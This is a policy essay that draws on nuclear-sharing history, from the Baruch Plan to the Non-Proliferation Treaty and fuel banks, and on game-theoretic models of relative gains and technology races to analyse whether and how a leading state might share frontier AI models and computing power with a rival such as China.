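Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes were each enough to make the talks fail. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb, because Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his. Holloway thinks Stalin's close attention to the talks does not show that he wanted an agreement, since he also had an interest in denying Washington any political benefit from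 its nuclear monopoly.

Espionage made the American offer less valuable. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had passed details of the bomb's design to Soviet intelligence. The Americans had also published an official account of their project, which the Soviet secret police translated and printed in 30,000 copies. Moscow was already getting much of what Washington proposed to release in stages, without accepting any controls. The discovery of Soviet spying also weakened American trust in Moscow, though historians disagree about how much it changed policy.

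American support was also thin. Military leaders thought they needed the bomb to protect Europe from the much larger Soviet army, and many officials expected the American monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, believed Soviet uranium was too poor to use without a revolution in extraction. The consultants had expected the American position to change profoundly in five to twenty years. The Soviet test came less than three and a half years after their report, close to when Bush and Conant had predicted.

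Inspections would have remained an obstacle even with more sincere negotiators. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet facilities to attack, and Stalin saw foreign inspectors as a threat to his regime. Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine success only under very different conditions, such as military equality between the two powers or Stalin's early death. Their evidence is better on the American side because historians have had less access to Soviet records. A fairer order of steps would have addressed Gromyko's main public objection, but it probably wouldn't have removed Stalin's reasons for wanting a bomb.

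The failure of the Baruch Plan led some Americans to propose force. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot wanted Washington to threaten to bomb Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the plan. Fearon describes this kind of preventive attack, in which the leading state strikes because it fears losing its advantage. Zaidi and Dafoe think the attack did not happen because the public was tired of war, a Soviet invasion of Europe would probably have followed, and officials were too confident in their lead to feel much urgency.

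### How the United States cut off Britain

Britain started the first serious bomb programme and then moved its scientists into the American one. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Churchill and Roosevelt promised that their countries would never use the bomb against each other, and would not use it against anyone else or pass information to third parties without each other's consent. In September 1944 they agreed to continue full cooperation after the war unless both countries decided to end it.

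These were secret agreements between two leaders, and most of Congress knew nothing about them. In August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after the senator who introduced it. It barred the government from giving secret nuclear information to any foreign country, with the death penalty for the worst violations. Congress had tightened the bill after news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that included a British physicist. Brien McMahon later said he would have written the law differently if he had known about the wartime agreements.

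British ministers decided in January 1947 to build their own bomb. Prime Minister Clement Attlee later explained that Britain could not leave itself wholly in American hands. In January 1948, Britain gave up its right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb, and got limited technical exchanges in return. Talks about fuller cooperation broke down after Fuchs confessed in 1950.

Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In July 1958 Congress allowed the government to share weapon designs with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on their own, which in practice meant only Britain. The two governments signed a Mutual Defence Agreement the next day. Because Britain had built its own weapons, Washington had little secrecy left to lose by sharing with London and could get British designs in return. Allies without a weapons programme,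 which had little to offer in exchange, got nothing comparable.

In October 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a sample atomic bomb and technical help, but in June 1959 it refused to deliver the bomb, and in 1960 it withdrew its experts. Chinese scientists finished the work themselves and tested a bomb in October 1964. They called the project 596, after the year and month of the Soviet refusal.

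### Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

President Eisenhower proposed a more modest kind of sharing in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. The nuclear powers would give an international agency some of their fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, but it never became the large bank of material Eisenhower had described. Instead, the United States signed direct agreements with about forty countries within a few years, supplied research reactors and fuel, and trained foreign scientists.

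Some recipients used this help for weapons. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied its heavy water. India promised to use them only for peaceful purposes, but the deal gave outsiders no effective right to inspect. In 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from that reactor and described the test as peaceful.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, attached stricter conditions to civilian help. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Its main exchange has four parts:

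- Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.
- They also accept safeguards, meaning that they declare their nuclear material and let the IAEA check it.
- Article IV affirms their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information.
- Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

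About 190 countries have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members without nuclear weapons received reactors, training, medical isotopes and access to the international nuclear trade. They also got some assurance that their neighbours were not building bombs, which mattered more to many of them than the technology. Political scientists have since built a formal model of this exchange of technology for restraint.

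Many members nevertheless call the treaty unequal. It allows five countries to keep weapons that it forbids to everyone else, and only the others have to accept IAEA safeguards. Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament, and the five still have thousands of warheads, although the world total has fallen by more than four-fifths since the 1980s. India, which refused to join, called the arrangement nuclear apartheid. In 2008 the main supplier countries allowed India to buy civilian nuclear technology, so a country that had built bombs outside the treaty received much of what members had got for agreeing not to build them.

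In the 1960s, some engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions. In Article V of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear powers promised to share the benefits of such explosions with other members at a low price that excluded research costs, while keeping control of the devices. No country ever used the service, because the explosions caused radioactive contamination and were unpopular.

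Safeguards work best on material that a country has declared. Inspectors compare the country's records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. They can aim to account for definite amounts, since the IAEA assumes that a first bomb might need about eight kilograms of plutonium. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq, a treaty member, had run a large secret programme alongside its declared work. The IAEA then drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but members can choose whether to sign it.

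### Fuel banks and the wish for independence

Article IV created a problem because the same machines can make reactor fuel and bomb material. Less than one percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that splits easily. Enrichment raises that share to about 3 to 5 percent for most power reactors and to about 90 percent for a bomb. A country that enriches uranium for reactor fuel has already done most of the work of enriching it for a bomb.

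A guaranteed fuel supply was meant to make national enrichment unnecessary. Russia set up a reserve at Angarsk in Siberia in 2010, and the IAEA stocked its own bank in Kazakhstan in 2019. The IAEA bank holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to fill one large reactor. Warren Buffett gave $50 million towards it, and several governments contributed the rest. A country that has kept its safeguards agreement can buy from the bank if political events interrupt its normal supply.

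Several countries had reason to doubt promises of supply. In 1974 the United States stopped taking new enrichment orders and made some existing ones conditional, including those for reactors in Brazil. Brazil turned to West Germany the next year and later developed its own enrichment. Under the Shah, Iran bought a stake in Eurodif, an enrichment company based in France, but after the 1979 revolution it never received enriched uranium from the company. Iranian officials have cited this ever since as a reason for wanting their own enrichment plants.

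The explanation is only partly convincing. Iran built its enrichment plant at Natanz in secret, and for years it had no power reactor that needed the plant's fuel. Fuel banks help a country that fears a cutoff but not one that wants the option of a bomb, and both can give the same public reason for enriching. Developing countries also worried that richer ones would use the banks as an excuse to limit their rights under Article IV. Unlike Iran, the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment, in a 2009 agreement with Washington, and bought its reactors and fuel abroad.

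A reactor operator who loses a fuel supplier usually has a year or more before the next refuelling, and can stockpile fuel to last longer. Foreign users of Anthropic's models had no such interval in June 2026. A guarantee of hosted access would therefore have to work much faster than a fuel bank, or give users something they could keep.

When Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s, Russia sent fuel for Ukrainian power stations as the warheads left. This exchange worked because each side could stop if the other did. Ukraine also received assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Russia broke its assurance in 2014, when Ukraine no longer had any warheads to withhold.

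### Launch locks and Reagan's missile shield

The United States shared one nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union fairly easily. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that soldiers or allies could not fire them without authorisation. In December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the idea in a public speech. He did so partly in the hope that Soviet officials would adopt something similar, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been as disastrous for the United States as for anyone.

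The Americans shared the principle of the locks and kept the detailed designs and codes secret. Soviet engineers could build their own version without having to trust American parts, and the information did not help them attack. It is hard to tell how much the Soviets learned from the exchange, because they had their own reasons to keep control of their weapons. Sheehan proposes a similar exchange for AI, in which officials would share safety methods that add little to a rival's capabilities.

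Sharing the launch locks themselves would have been harder. After 2001, American officials considered giving them to Pakistan, but legal limits stood in the way, and Pakistani officials feared that the hardware might contain a hidden switch to disable their weapons. The United States instead paid for other security equipment and training.

Reagan's offer was far more ambitious. In 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to research a shield against nuclear missiles, and he later promised to share the results with Moscow. He seems to have meant it, and he saw a shared shield as insurance for a world without nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders feared that a country with a shield could strike first and then stop whatever missiles its victim had left.

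Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe Ronald Reagan's promise to share the American missile shield. At Geneva in November 1985, he asked why he should, when the United States did not share its most advanced technology even with its allies. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he added that Washington would not sell the Soviet Union oil equipment or even milking machines, and that sharing the shield would cause a second American revolution. The two leaders came close to agreeing to eliminate their ballistic missiles, but the talks broke down because Gorbachev wanted to confine work on the shield to laboratories for ten years and Reagan refused.

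Gorbachev judged the offer by American behaviour rather than by Reagan's sincerity. Reagan had little more than two years left in office, Congress could have blocked the transfer, and the technology did not yet exist. The United States could also have deployed the technology first and decided later whether to share it. Beijing would have the same doubts about a promise to share a future AI model as long as Washington restricts sales of much less powerful technology.

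### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) applies the Baruch Plan to superintelligent AI and suggests that partial, targeted controls may be far more feasible than a single monopoly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty supports this, since it has lasted more than fifty years without eliminating nuclear arsenals. Zaidi and Dafoe draw other lessons that do not depend on the details of uranium: each stage of an agreement favours one side, inspection exposes the country being inspected, and leaders misjudge how long their lead will last. They warn that these lessons come from one case, whose outcome a single shock might have changed.

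They also list differences from nuclear technology that make AI harder to share or control. In 1946 the American government owned the plants, the bombs and most of the secrets, so Truman could offer them. Private companies own today's leading AI models. A letter from Washington could stop Anthropic from serving foreigners, but forcing the company to give China its model weights would take much more, and shareholders and Congress would both resist.

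AI also has much more civilian value than nuclear energy. Nuclear energy had almost no commercial use in 1946, and a country can still have electricity, hospitals and industry without it. Companies already use AI throughout the economy, so states would give up far more by accepting limits on it. The treaty's distinction between peaceful and military use is also weaker for AI. The nearest equivalent to the denatured fuel of 1946 is a model's safeguards, which do not restrict a user who holds the weights.

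The most important physical difference between nuclear technology and AI is that AI models can be copied. A government whose spy learned how to make a bomb in 1945 still had years of industrial work to do. The consultants expected a secret programme to be too big to hide because it would need this work. Someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product. A strategic balance of plants would not work in the same way for AI, since a country could seize a data centre, copy the weights and move them elsewhere.

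Chips are the nearest equivalent to fissile material, because inspectors could count them. But ordinary businesses use the same chips in enormous numbers, and no known number of chips marks the threshold for a dangerous model, as eight kilograms of plutonium does for a bomb. Better methods also keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. Verifying an AI agreement therefore requires checking what the chips are doing as well as where they are.

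A country can also have enough nuclear weapons. Once it can retaliate after any attack, it gains little from having more, so it can accept a smaller arsenal than its rival's. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being worth having. If they are right, a lagging state would have trouble saying how much access was enough, and a leading state could never be sure that its rival wouldn't ask for more.

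## When does a leading state gain by sharing with a rival?

A leading state that shares AI with a rival makes the rival stronger. The leader may still gain if the deal earns it money, makes dangerous accidents less likely or persuades the rival to give up something worse. Political scientists have argued since the 1980s over how much a state should mind when a rival profits from a deal. More recently, researchers have used game theory to study when a leader could persuade a laggard to drop out of a technology race by sharing some of its discoveries.

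### How much the leader minds the rival's gain

Suppose that sharing AI would bring the leader benefits worth 6 and the laggard benefits worth 10. A leader that cared only about its own benefits would accept. A leader that also worried about relative gains, meaning what it gets compared with what its rival gets, might not. A simple formula for this is:

U = own gain − k × rival's gain

Suppose a deal would gain the leader 6 units and the rival 10, and let k measure how much the leader minds each unit the rival gains. The deal's value to the leader is U = 6 − 10k, so the leader accepts only when k is below 0.6. If k is 0.3, the deal is worth 3 to the leader, but if k is 0.8, it is worth −2 and the leader turns it down, even though it would have made both states better off.

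The political scientist Joseph Grieco put this worry at the centre of his *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), arguing that states mostly want to stop others from improving their position, even when they have no wish to dominate anyone. His formula applies k to the difference between the two gains, which is 4 in this example, so the leader would accept the deal if k were no higher than 1.5. The two formulas differ most when the leader gains more than the laggard. Grieco's formula then counts the difference in the leader's favour, while the simple one still subtracts something for the laggard's new strength. The simple formula suits AI better, because a rival with a new way to attack computer networks is dangerous even if the leader gained more from the deal.

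Lieshout (1992) objected in *Neo-institutional realism* that Grieco had neglected what would happen without a deal. A state may resent an ally's larger share and still join the alliance if the alternative is destruction. Similarly, if the laggard in AI would get 7 of its 10 anyway, through its own research and by copying the leader's models, sharing adds only 3. The leader then accepts as long as k is below 2. Chinese models trail American ones so closely that China will get much of what the United States might share even without a deal. This is less true of a tightly held model such as Mythos.

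Even friendly states worry about relative gains. Grieco cites research that an attempt at European monetary union broke down between 1972 and 1976 partly because Britain, France, Ireland and Italy thought West Germany was gaining too much. Italy and Ireland received special subsidies to join its successor. Such payments change how the gains are divided, so a state with a high k may accept a deal it would otherwise refuse.

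### What raises or lowers the worry

Grieco expected k, a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, to stay above zero even between allies, though a state has much less to fear from a neighbour it will never fight. Some of his opponents thought relative gains would matter only in security relationships. AI is hard to classify on those terms because the same model can serve a bank and an army.

*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) argues that a state's concern for relative gains depends on the constraints it faces. In Powell's model, the most important constraint is whether force is a usable option. If war would be too destructive for anyone to start, the laggard cannot use its larger gain to conquer the leader, so the leader can focus on its own benefits. But if an attacker would lose little by fighting, the laggard might later use that gain to defeat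 the leader. As *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) explains, Powell later added that scholars had mistaken an effect for a cause. They used states' concern for relative gains to explain why states did not cooperate, when they should have asked what caused that concern.

By Powell's reasoning, nuclear weapons should lower k between the United States and China, because neither can expect to gain from a major war. But they routinely launch cyberattacks against each other, so that kind of force is already usable. The leading state should therefore have a different k for each thing it might share. It would have good reason to mind if sharing helped a rival hack into power stations, but little if it helped the rival detect a new pathogen.

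In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Duncan Snidal defends his finding that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. Suppose the leader has ten rivals and shares with only one of them. The rivals' average gain is then 1 instead of 10, and the leader accepts as long as k is below 6. Grieco replied that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. The ten-rival example also depends on weighting all rivals equally. Washington worries far more about China than about any other state, so their relationship is close to the two-state case, where concern about relative gains is strongest.

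### Trading discoveries for restraint

*The IAEA Solution*, a Centre for the Governance of AI study by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, analyses a race between two states in which each gains from new technology but both may suffer from its risks. The leader can share some discoveries in exchange for the laggard's agreement not to pursue another kind of technology. No outside authority enforces this pact. Each side keeps to it because the other would go back to racing if it didn't. The title refers to a similar exchange in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

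A simple example shows how such a bargain could work. Its numbers are illustrative, and it is much simpler than Stafford and Trager's model. Two states build up knowledge of AI, and the first to learn enough makes a breakthrough. Winning the race instead of losing it is worth 100 to either state. If the laggard races, it wins with probability q. It also makes everyday discoveries along the way, worth 2 after subtracting its research spending and the harm it suffers from its own accidents, so it would race even with no chance of winning. Those accidents would also harm the leader, reducing its payoff by 5.

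Under the bargain, the laggard stops competing for the breakthrough and the leader shares its everyday discoveries. The laggard gains 22 from these discoveries, and the leader loses 15 in advantage by sharing them. The laggard accepts if 22 is more than the 100q + 2 it expects from racing. The leader accepts if 15 is less than the 100q + 5 it expects to lose from a race.

| Laggard's chance of winning a race | Worth of racing to the laggard | Worth of the bargain to the laggard | Cost of a race to the leader | Cost of the bargain to the leader | Result |
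|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7 | 22 | 10 | 15 | The leader refuses |
| 15% | 17 | 22 | 20 | 15 | Both accept |
| 30% | 32 | 22 | 35 | 15 | The laggard refuses |

The bargain works only when the laggard's chance of winning the race is between 10 and 20 percent. Below that range, the laggard would accept, but the leader would rather risk a race it will almost certainly win. Above it, the laggard would rather race. Stafford and Trager similarly find that when the rewards of winning are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

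Fear of accidents makes agreement easier. If the laggard's research did 5 more units of damage to each state, the range would widen to between 5 and 25 percent. A leader that thinks its rival's AI could cause a disaster across borders therefore has a reason to share apart from the risk of losing the race. But both governments must believe in the danger, and a laggard will discount it if it suspects the leader of exaggerating to protect its lead.

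The bargain also depends on how much the breakthrough is worth. If it were worth only 20, the laggard would accept however far behind it was, but the leader would have too little to fear from a race to give anything away. If it were worth 1,000, as it might be to governments that expect a decisive strategic advantage, the bargain would work only when the laggard's chance of winning was between 1 and 2 percent, and no intelligence agency could estimate a rival's chances that precisely. Sharing everyday discoveries is therefore a plausible way to settle a race for a large commercial and military advantage, but a poor one if either side thinks the race will decide its survival.

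### Why the laggard must be able to resume the race

Paying the laggard to stop development would fail whether the leader paid once or regularly. After a single large payment, the laggard could take the money and carry on. With regular payments, the leader's laboratories would keep working while the laggard's stood idle, so the gap would grow. Eventually the laggard might be so far behind that it would not bother to restart, and the leader would then have no reason to keep paying.

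A laggard that foresees this would want to resume racing shortly before it became too weak. The leader would expect that and stop sharing a little earlier, so the laggard would want to resume earlier still. If both follow this reasoning back to the beginning, they may never make the deal. This is another commitment problem, and it arises because the laggard loses power by not racing.

Sharing knowledge can avoid this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to catch up with the leader. If the leader stops sharing, the laggard can rejoin the race with about the same chance of winning as before. Stafford and Trager find that bargains over technology can therefore hold when the leader cannot credibly promise to compensate the laggard.

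Hosted access gives a laggard the benefits of the leader's model but little of the knowledge needed to build one. The laggard could use the model to treat patients, write software and design factories, and still lose its ability to build a frontier model as its engineers left for other work and its methods went out of date. If the leader ended access after several years, the laggard would have no strong programme to go back to. It could protect itself by distilling the model or keeping a research team at work, but the leader would see either as a breach.

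The leader would prefer to share things that don't help the laggard to race, such as a finished medical tool. But the leader keeps its word because the laggard is able to race, and knowledge that preserves this ability would also help a laggard that intends to cheat.

### When neither side sees everything

The laggard can secretly continue research that the agreement forbids, and the leader can withhold its best discoveries. Stafford and Trager find that a bargain can survive even if neither government can monitor the other perfectly.

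The example shows why the laggard might not cheat even if it could. Suppose its chance in an open race is 15 percent, so the bargain is worth 5 more to it than racing. A small secret programme would cost 3 and give it a 4 percent chance of winning the breakthrough, and that chance is worth 4. If the leader had a 40 percent chance of finding out and returning to the race, the laggard would also lose 2 on average (40 percent of 5). Cheating would therefore leave the laggard 1 worse off. If the secret programme had a 10 percent chance of winning, cheating would leave the laggard 5 better off.

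The leader therefore needs to detect only programmes large enough to have a real chance of winning, and these are harder to hide because they need a lot of chips, power and engineers. But a laggard that stole the leader's nearly finished model could win without a large programme of its own, so the leader would also have to secure its model weights and methods.

Hidden discoveries cause a different problem, because a laggard that receives nothing for a year cannot tell whether the leader is cheating or has made little progress. Requiring an agreed amount of knowledge every six months would spare the laggard from guessing, but a leader whose research had stalled would miss a delivery, look dishonest and perhaps restart the race by accident. A dishonest leader could also deliver on time and leave out its best work. Concealing progress towards the breakthrough would matter less, because the laggard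 has already agreed not to compete for it.

More openness does not always make a race safer. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that trade safety against speed. In the model, a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of victory. Disaster is less likely when each side's abilities are public than when they are private, except in races where a small lead matters this much. One likely reason for the exception is that a state which learns it is only slightly behind can see how much it would gain by cutting corners.

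### Proposals to trade AI benefits for commitments

*Sharing the AI Windfall*, a policy essay about how the United States might use the benefits of AI in bargaining, distinguishes two kinds of offer. Benefit-sharing gives another state something useful, such as money, medical technology or monitored use of a model, without changing the balance of power much. Power-sharing makes the other state significantly stronger, for example by giving it unmonitored use of the best models or a say in how the leader uses them. The line between them is blurry, according to the essay, since enough money also brings power.

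Monitored access is hosted access on terms that the leader can adjust. According to the essay, the United States could share a model one to three generations old, or a narrow model built for a single purpose such as healthcare. It could also limit the model's speed or the number of copies running at once, and choose between real-time checks and occasional audits. Each restriction lowers the risk to the leader but also reduces what the laggard will give in return.

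The essay suggests sharing narrow models with rivals if those models help defence more than attack. In return, the rival would credibly commit to stop certain high-risk development and not to undermine the American lead, for instance by stealing weights. For a wider group of countries, the essay draws on Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal. Members of a coalition would regulate AI safety at home, stop harmful capabilities from spreading, and receive shared benefits to compensate for the burden.

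A conditional treaty relies less on the leader giving things away. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose strict oversight of developers that use more than a set amount of computing power for training. Auditors would examine each developer's models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could then pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The leader would accept the same checks as its rival, although it would lose more from a pause if it had more advanced projects under way.

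| Arrangement | What the leader gives | What it gets | How the leader could cheat | How the laggard could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored access | Hosted use of a model | A promise of restraint, and sight of the laggard's requests | Weaken or end access once the laggard depends on it | Distil the model, or continue research in secret |
| Narrow defensive models | Tools to protect networks or detect pathogens | A promise to stop high-risk work and theft | Withhold updates, or conceal flaws in the tools | Study the tools to find gaps in the leader's defences |
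| Discoveries for restraint | Knowledge, on a timetable | The laggard's withdrawal from one line of research | Keep back the best work | Apply the shared knowledge to the forbidden research |
| Conditional treaty | Audits of its own projects, and a pause if they fail | The same from the laggard | Put pressure on the auditors, or train in secret | Hide chips, or train just below the limit |

Sharing discoveries could undermine a limit on computing power, because the lagging state could use better methods to do dangerous work below the limit. Scholefield and colleagues found that proposals for such treaties set the limit anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a ten-thousandfold range, and some researchers would revise it every couple of months. Current tests also cannot certify that a model is safe, so two rivals could read the same audit results and disagree about whether the leader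 had to pause.

Benefit-sharing will probably not persuade China to stop developing its most advanced AI. *Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that persuading it might take credible power-sharing, and the earlier example supports this. A laggard with a 30 percent chance of winning refuses shared discoveries worth 22, because racing is worth 32. It would accept if the leader also promised it a share of the breakthrough worth more than 10. The leader could promise up to 20 without ending up worse off, so a deal is possible in principle.

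This promise is hard to trust because the leader would hand over that share after it had won. The essay suggests several ways to make such promises more credible, including a record of keeping smaller ones, treaties that Congress ratifies, and valuable assets that a state forfeits if it cheats. Agreements could also proceed in small, reversible steps. For example, China might halt its programme without dismantling it, so it could restart if the United States broke its word. But a halted programme loses value every month unless its staff keep receiving new knowledge. The essay also accepts that all these methods may fail as the leader approaches a decisive advantage. A joint laboratory would give the laggard a share of control earlier, while it could still respond to a breach.

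### Objections to sharing

*Sharing the AI Windfall* warns that sharing useful technologies could speed up dangerous AI development by the laggard, especially if it later abandons the agreement. A leader can reduce this risk by sharing only older discoveries, which the laggard would soon have found or copied anyway, but the laggard will give up less for them. Suppose a delay cut the value of the shared discoveries to the laggard from 22 to 12, and the leader's loss from sharing them from 15 to 5. The leader would then agree whatever the size of its lead, but the laggard would agree only if its chance of winning was below 10 percent. Older discoveries can therefore keep a weak rival out of a race, but are unlikely to satisfy one that trails by a few months.

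A more productive rival can afford a stronger army, even if the leader shares only civilian technology. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) model this danger with a technology leader and a laggard that divide their resources between weapons and ordinary production. A transfer can affect both countries directly, by changing what they produce, and indirectly, by changing how much they arm. The leader should account for the change in arming before it agrees. In the first example, if the leader had to spend 3 of its 6 on extra defence, it would accept only if k were below 0.3.

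Supporters of sharing can reply that the lagging state's army will improve even without the deal, and that a large nuclear arsenal limits what either army can achieve. This is a reasonable defense of sharing general economic benefits, but a weak one for sharing tools that find software flaws. An attacker can use those tools without starting a war, and monitoring the service may not reveal what a user intends to do with the answers.

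Sharing can reward threats. In the example, a laggard with a 5 percent chance of winning gets nothing and one with a 15 percent chance gets 22. The weaker state has a reason to spend more on AI, or to exaggerate its progress, until the leader gains by sharing with it. Other countries would notice. A leader could offer the same terms to every state that accepts the same limits, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty was meant to do, so that nobody gained by threatening first. India's 2008 exemption suggests that a leader may struggle to keep to such a rule when a large country defies it. The leader can at least distinguish between a rival that offers to give up research and one that threatens an attack. In return for access, the first would accept restraints that the leader can check to some extent, but sharing with the second would mainly teach it that threats work.

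The leader may also invest less if it has to share the results. A discovery that costs 8 and earns 10 is worth pursuing, but not if immediate sharing reduces the earnings to 7. A period of exclusive use, similar to a patent, would preserve much of the reward, and the leader would still keep the breakthrough for itself. Since private companies make most of the discoveries, their government would probably have to compensate them as well. Governments that fear accidents might even welcome some loss of speed. But if the leader slowed down so much that the laggard's chance of winning rose above 20 percent, the laggard would do better to leave the bargain and race.

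## Could two rival states have equal use of the same model?

Two states can sign a contract that gives both the same right to use a model and still get very different things from it. One may have seven times as many chips to run it on, or start using it months earlier, or face a rival whose networks are easier to break into. Equal access can therefore mean at least three things:

- **Equal rights:** both states may use the same version, from the same day, for the same purposes.
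- **Equal ability:** both can get the same amount of work out of the model, because they have similar computing power, data and engineers.
- **Equal effect:** the model adds as much to one state's power as to the other's.

A treaty can grant two rival states equal rights to use a model, but equal ability to use it would also require a transfer of chips or a guaranteed share of someone else's chips. Nobody can promise that the model will have equal effect for both states, because its effect depends partly on weaknesses that both hide.

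### Computing power

In 2025 the United States controlled about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power and China 15 percent, according to Abecassis and colleagues. If both countries used the same model equally efficiently, the United States could run five times as many copies as China, or run each copy five times as long on a problem. The United States would have to transfer 30 percent of the world's AI computing power to China for each country to have 45 percent.

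Those shares come from Epoch AI's May 2025 count of large chip clusters. Epoch AI's newer *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and China's own production to estimate that 72 percent of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. That is a ratio of just over seven to one, and splitting their combined share equally would give each country 41 percent.

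The Chinese figures are uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the count of Chinese clusters as a lower bound because it includes only systems that outsiders could verify. Smuggling is another gap in the data. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a third of China's total, though the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the 10 percent excludes all of these chips, the American advantage is closer to five to one.

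Moving 30 points would take the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if Washington let China buy three million H200s, which do about as many operations per second as H100s, China would gain more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Yet on Stanford's total and the newer shares, the United States would still have about two and a half times as much computing power as China, even if the United States bought no chips in the meantime. The Council opposes such sales because they would help Chinese laboratories catch up.

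A single transfer would not keep the two countries level for long. The world's AI computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If the two countries started with equal amounts and acquired new chips in the recent ratio of 72 to 10, the United States would have about 2.7 times as much as China after another year of such growth. China could not make up the difference with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of the most advanced memory in 2028, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

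Equal computing power on paper would not guarantee equal use either. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. Counts of operations per second also leave out memory and the speed at which chips exchange data, which both affect how many copies of a model a data centre can run. The world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, and newer chips account for much of the difference. Since American law bars Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips, China is probably further behind in running models than its share of raw computing power suggests.

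Equal use of one model, however, does not require the two countries to have equal computing power overall. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, much of the world's AI computing power goes to other work, such as choosing advertisements and recommending videos. Two governments could agree to equal hours on one model and leave their other computing out of the agreement. But in a crisis, when equality would matter most, the country with more chips could switch them to that model and get more use of it.

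China can also rent computers abroad. According to Epoch AI, American rules generally allow Chinese customers to use cloud services outside China, subject to checks on who they are and what they do. The shares in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* don't reflect this use, because they count chips by owner rather than by user. Rented computers would narrow the gap in peacetime, but the US government could change the rules.

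A laggard that held the weights would have to run the model on its own scarce chips. Under hosted access, the supplier could reserve as many chips for the laggard as for itself without shipping any hardware.

The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as an equal share. China has about four times as many people as the United States. If the two countries split their combined 82 percent by population, China would get about 66 percentage points and the United States 16. Washington would surely reject that, but Beijing could reasonably argue that a model serving hospitals and schools should be shared according to how many patients and pupils each country has. For military use, an equal share for each state makes more sense.

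### The cost of getting a model late

A state that receives each model a few months after its rival has to do the same work with an older, less efficient one. Epoch AI's research on prices gives a rough idea of the cost. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests. In January 2025, a score of 75 percent on a graduate-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, another model reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

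The cost of reaching a fixed score fell 13-fold a year on average. If that trend continues, a delay of m months multiplies the cost by 13^(m/12). A state three months behind its rival pays about 1.9 times as much for the same result, and a state six months behind pays about 3.6 times as much. With the same budget as its rival, the first state gets about half as much done and the second about a quarter.

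The average conceals a large difference between new abilities and old ones. When a model first reaches a particular score, the cost of that score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year. Two years later the rate is down to 4.7-fold. Delay is therefore most expensive for the newest abilities:

| Delay | Ability reached two years ago | Average | Ability just reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times the cost | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
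| 3 months | 1.5 times | 1.9 times | 2.9 times |
| 6 months | 2.2 times | 3.6 times | 8.7 times |

These multiples are only a guide. The tests cover mathematics, science and games of skill, so they are a poor measure of a model's ability to run a factory or defend a network. Rates also vary between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another. At those rates, a state with a three-month delay would pay between 1.3 and 2.2 times as much.

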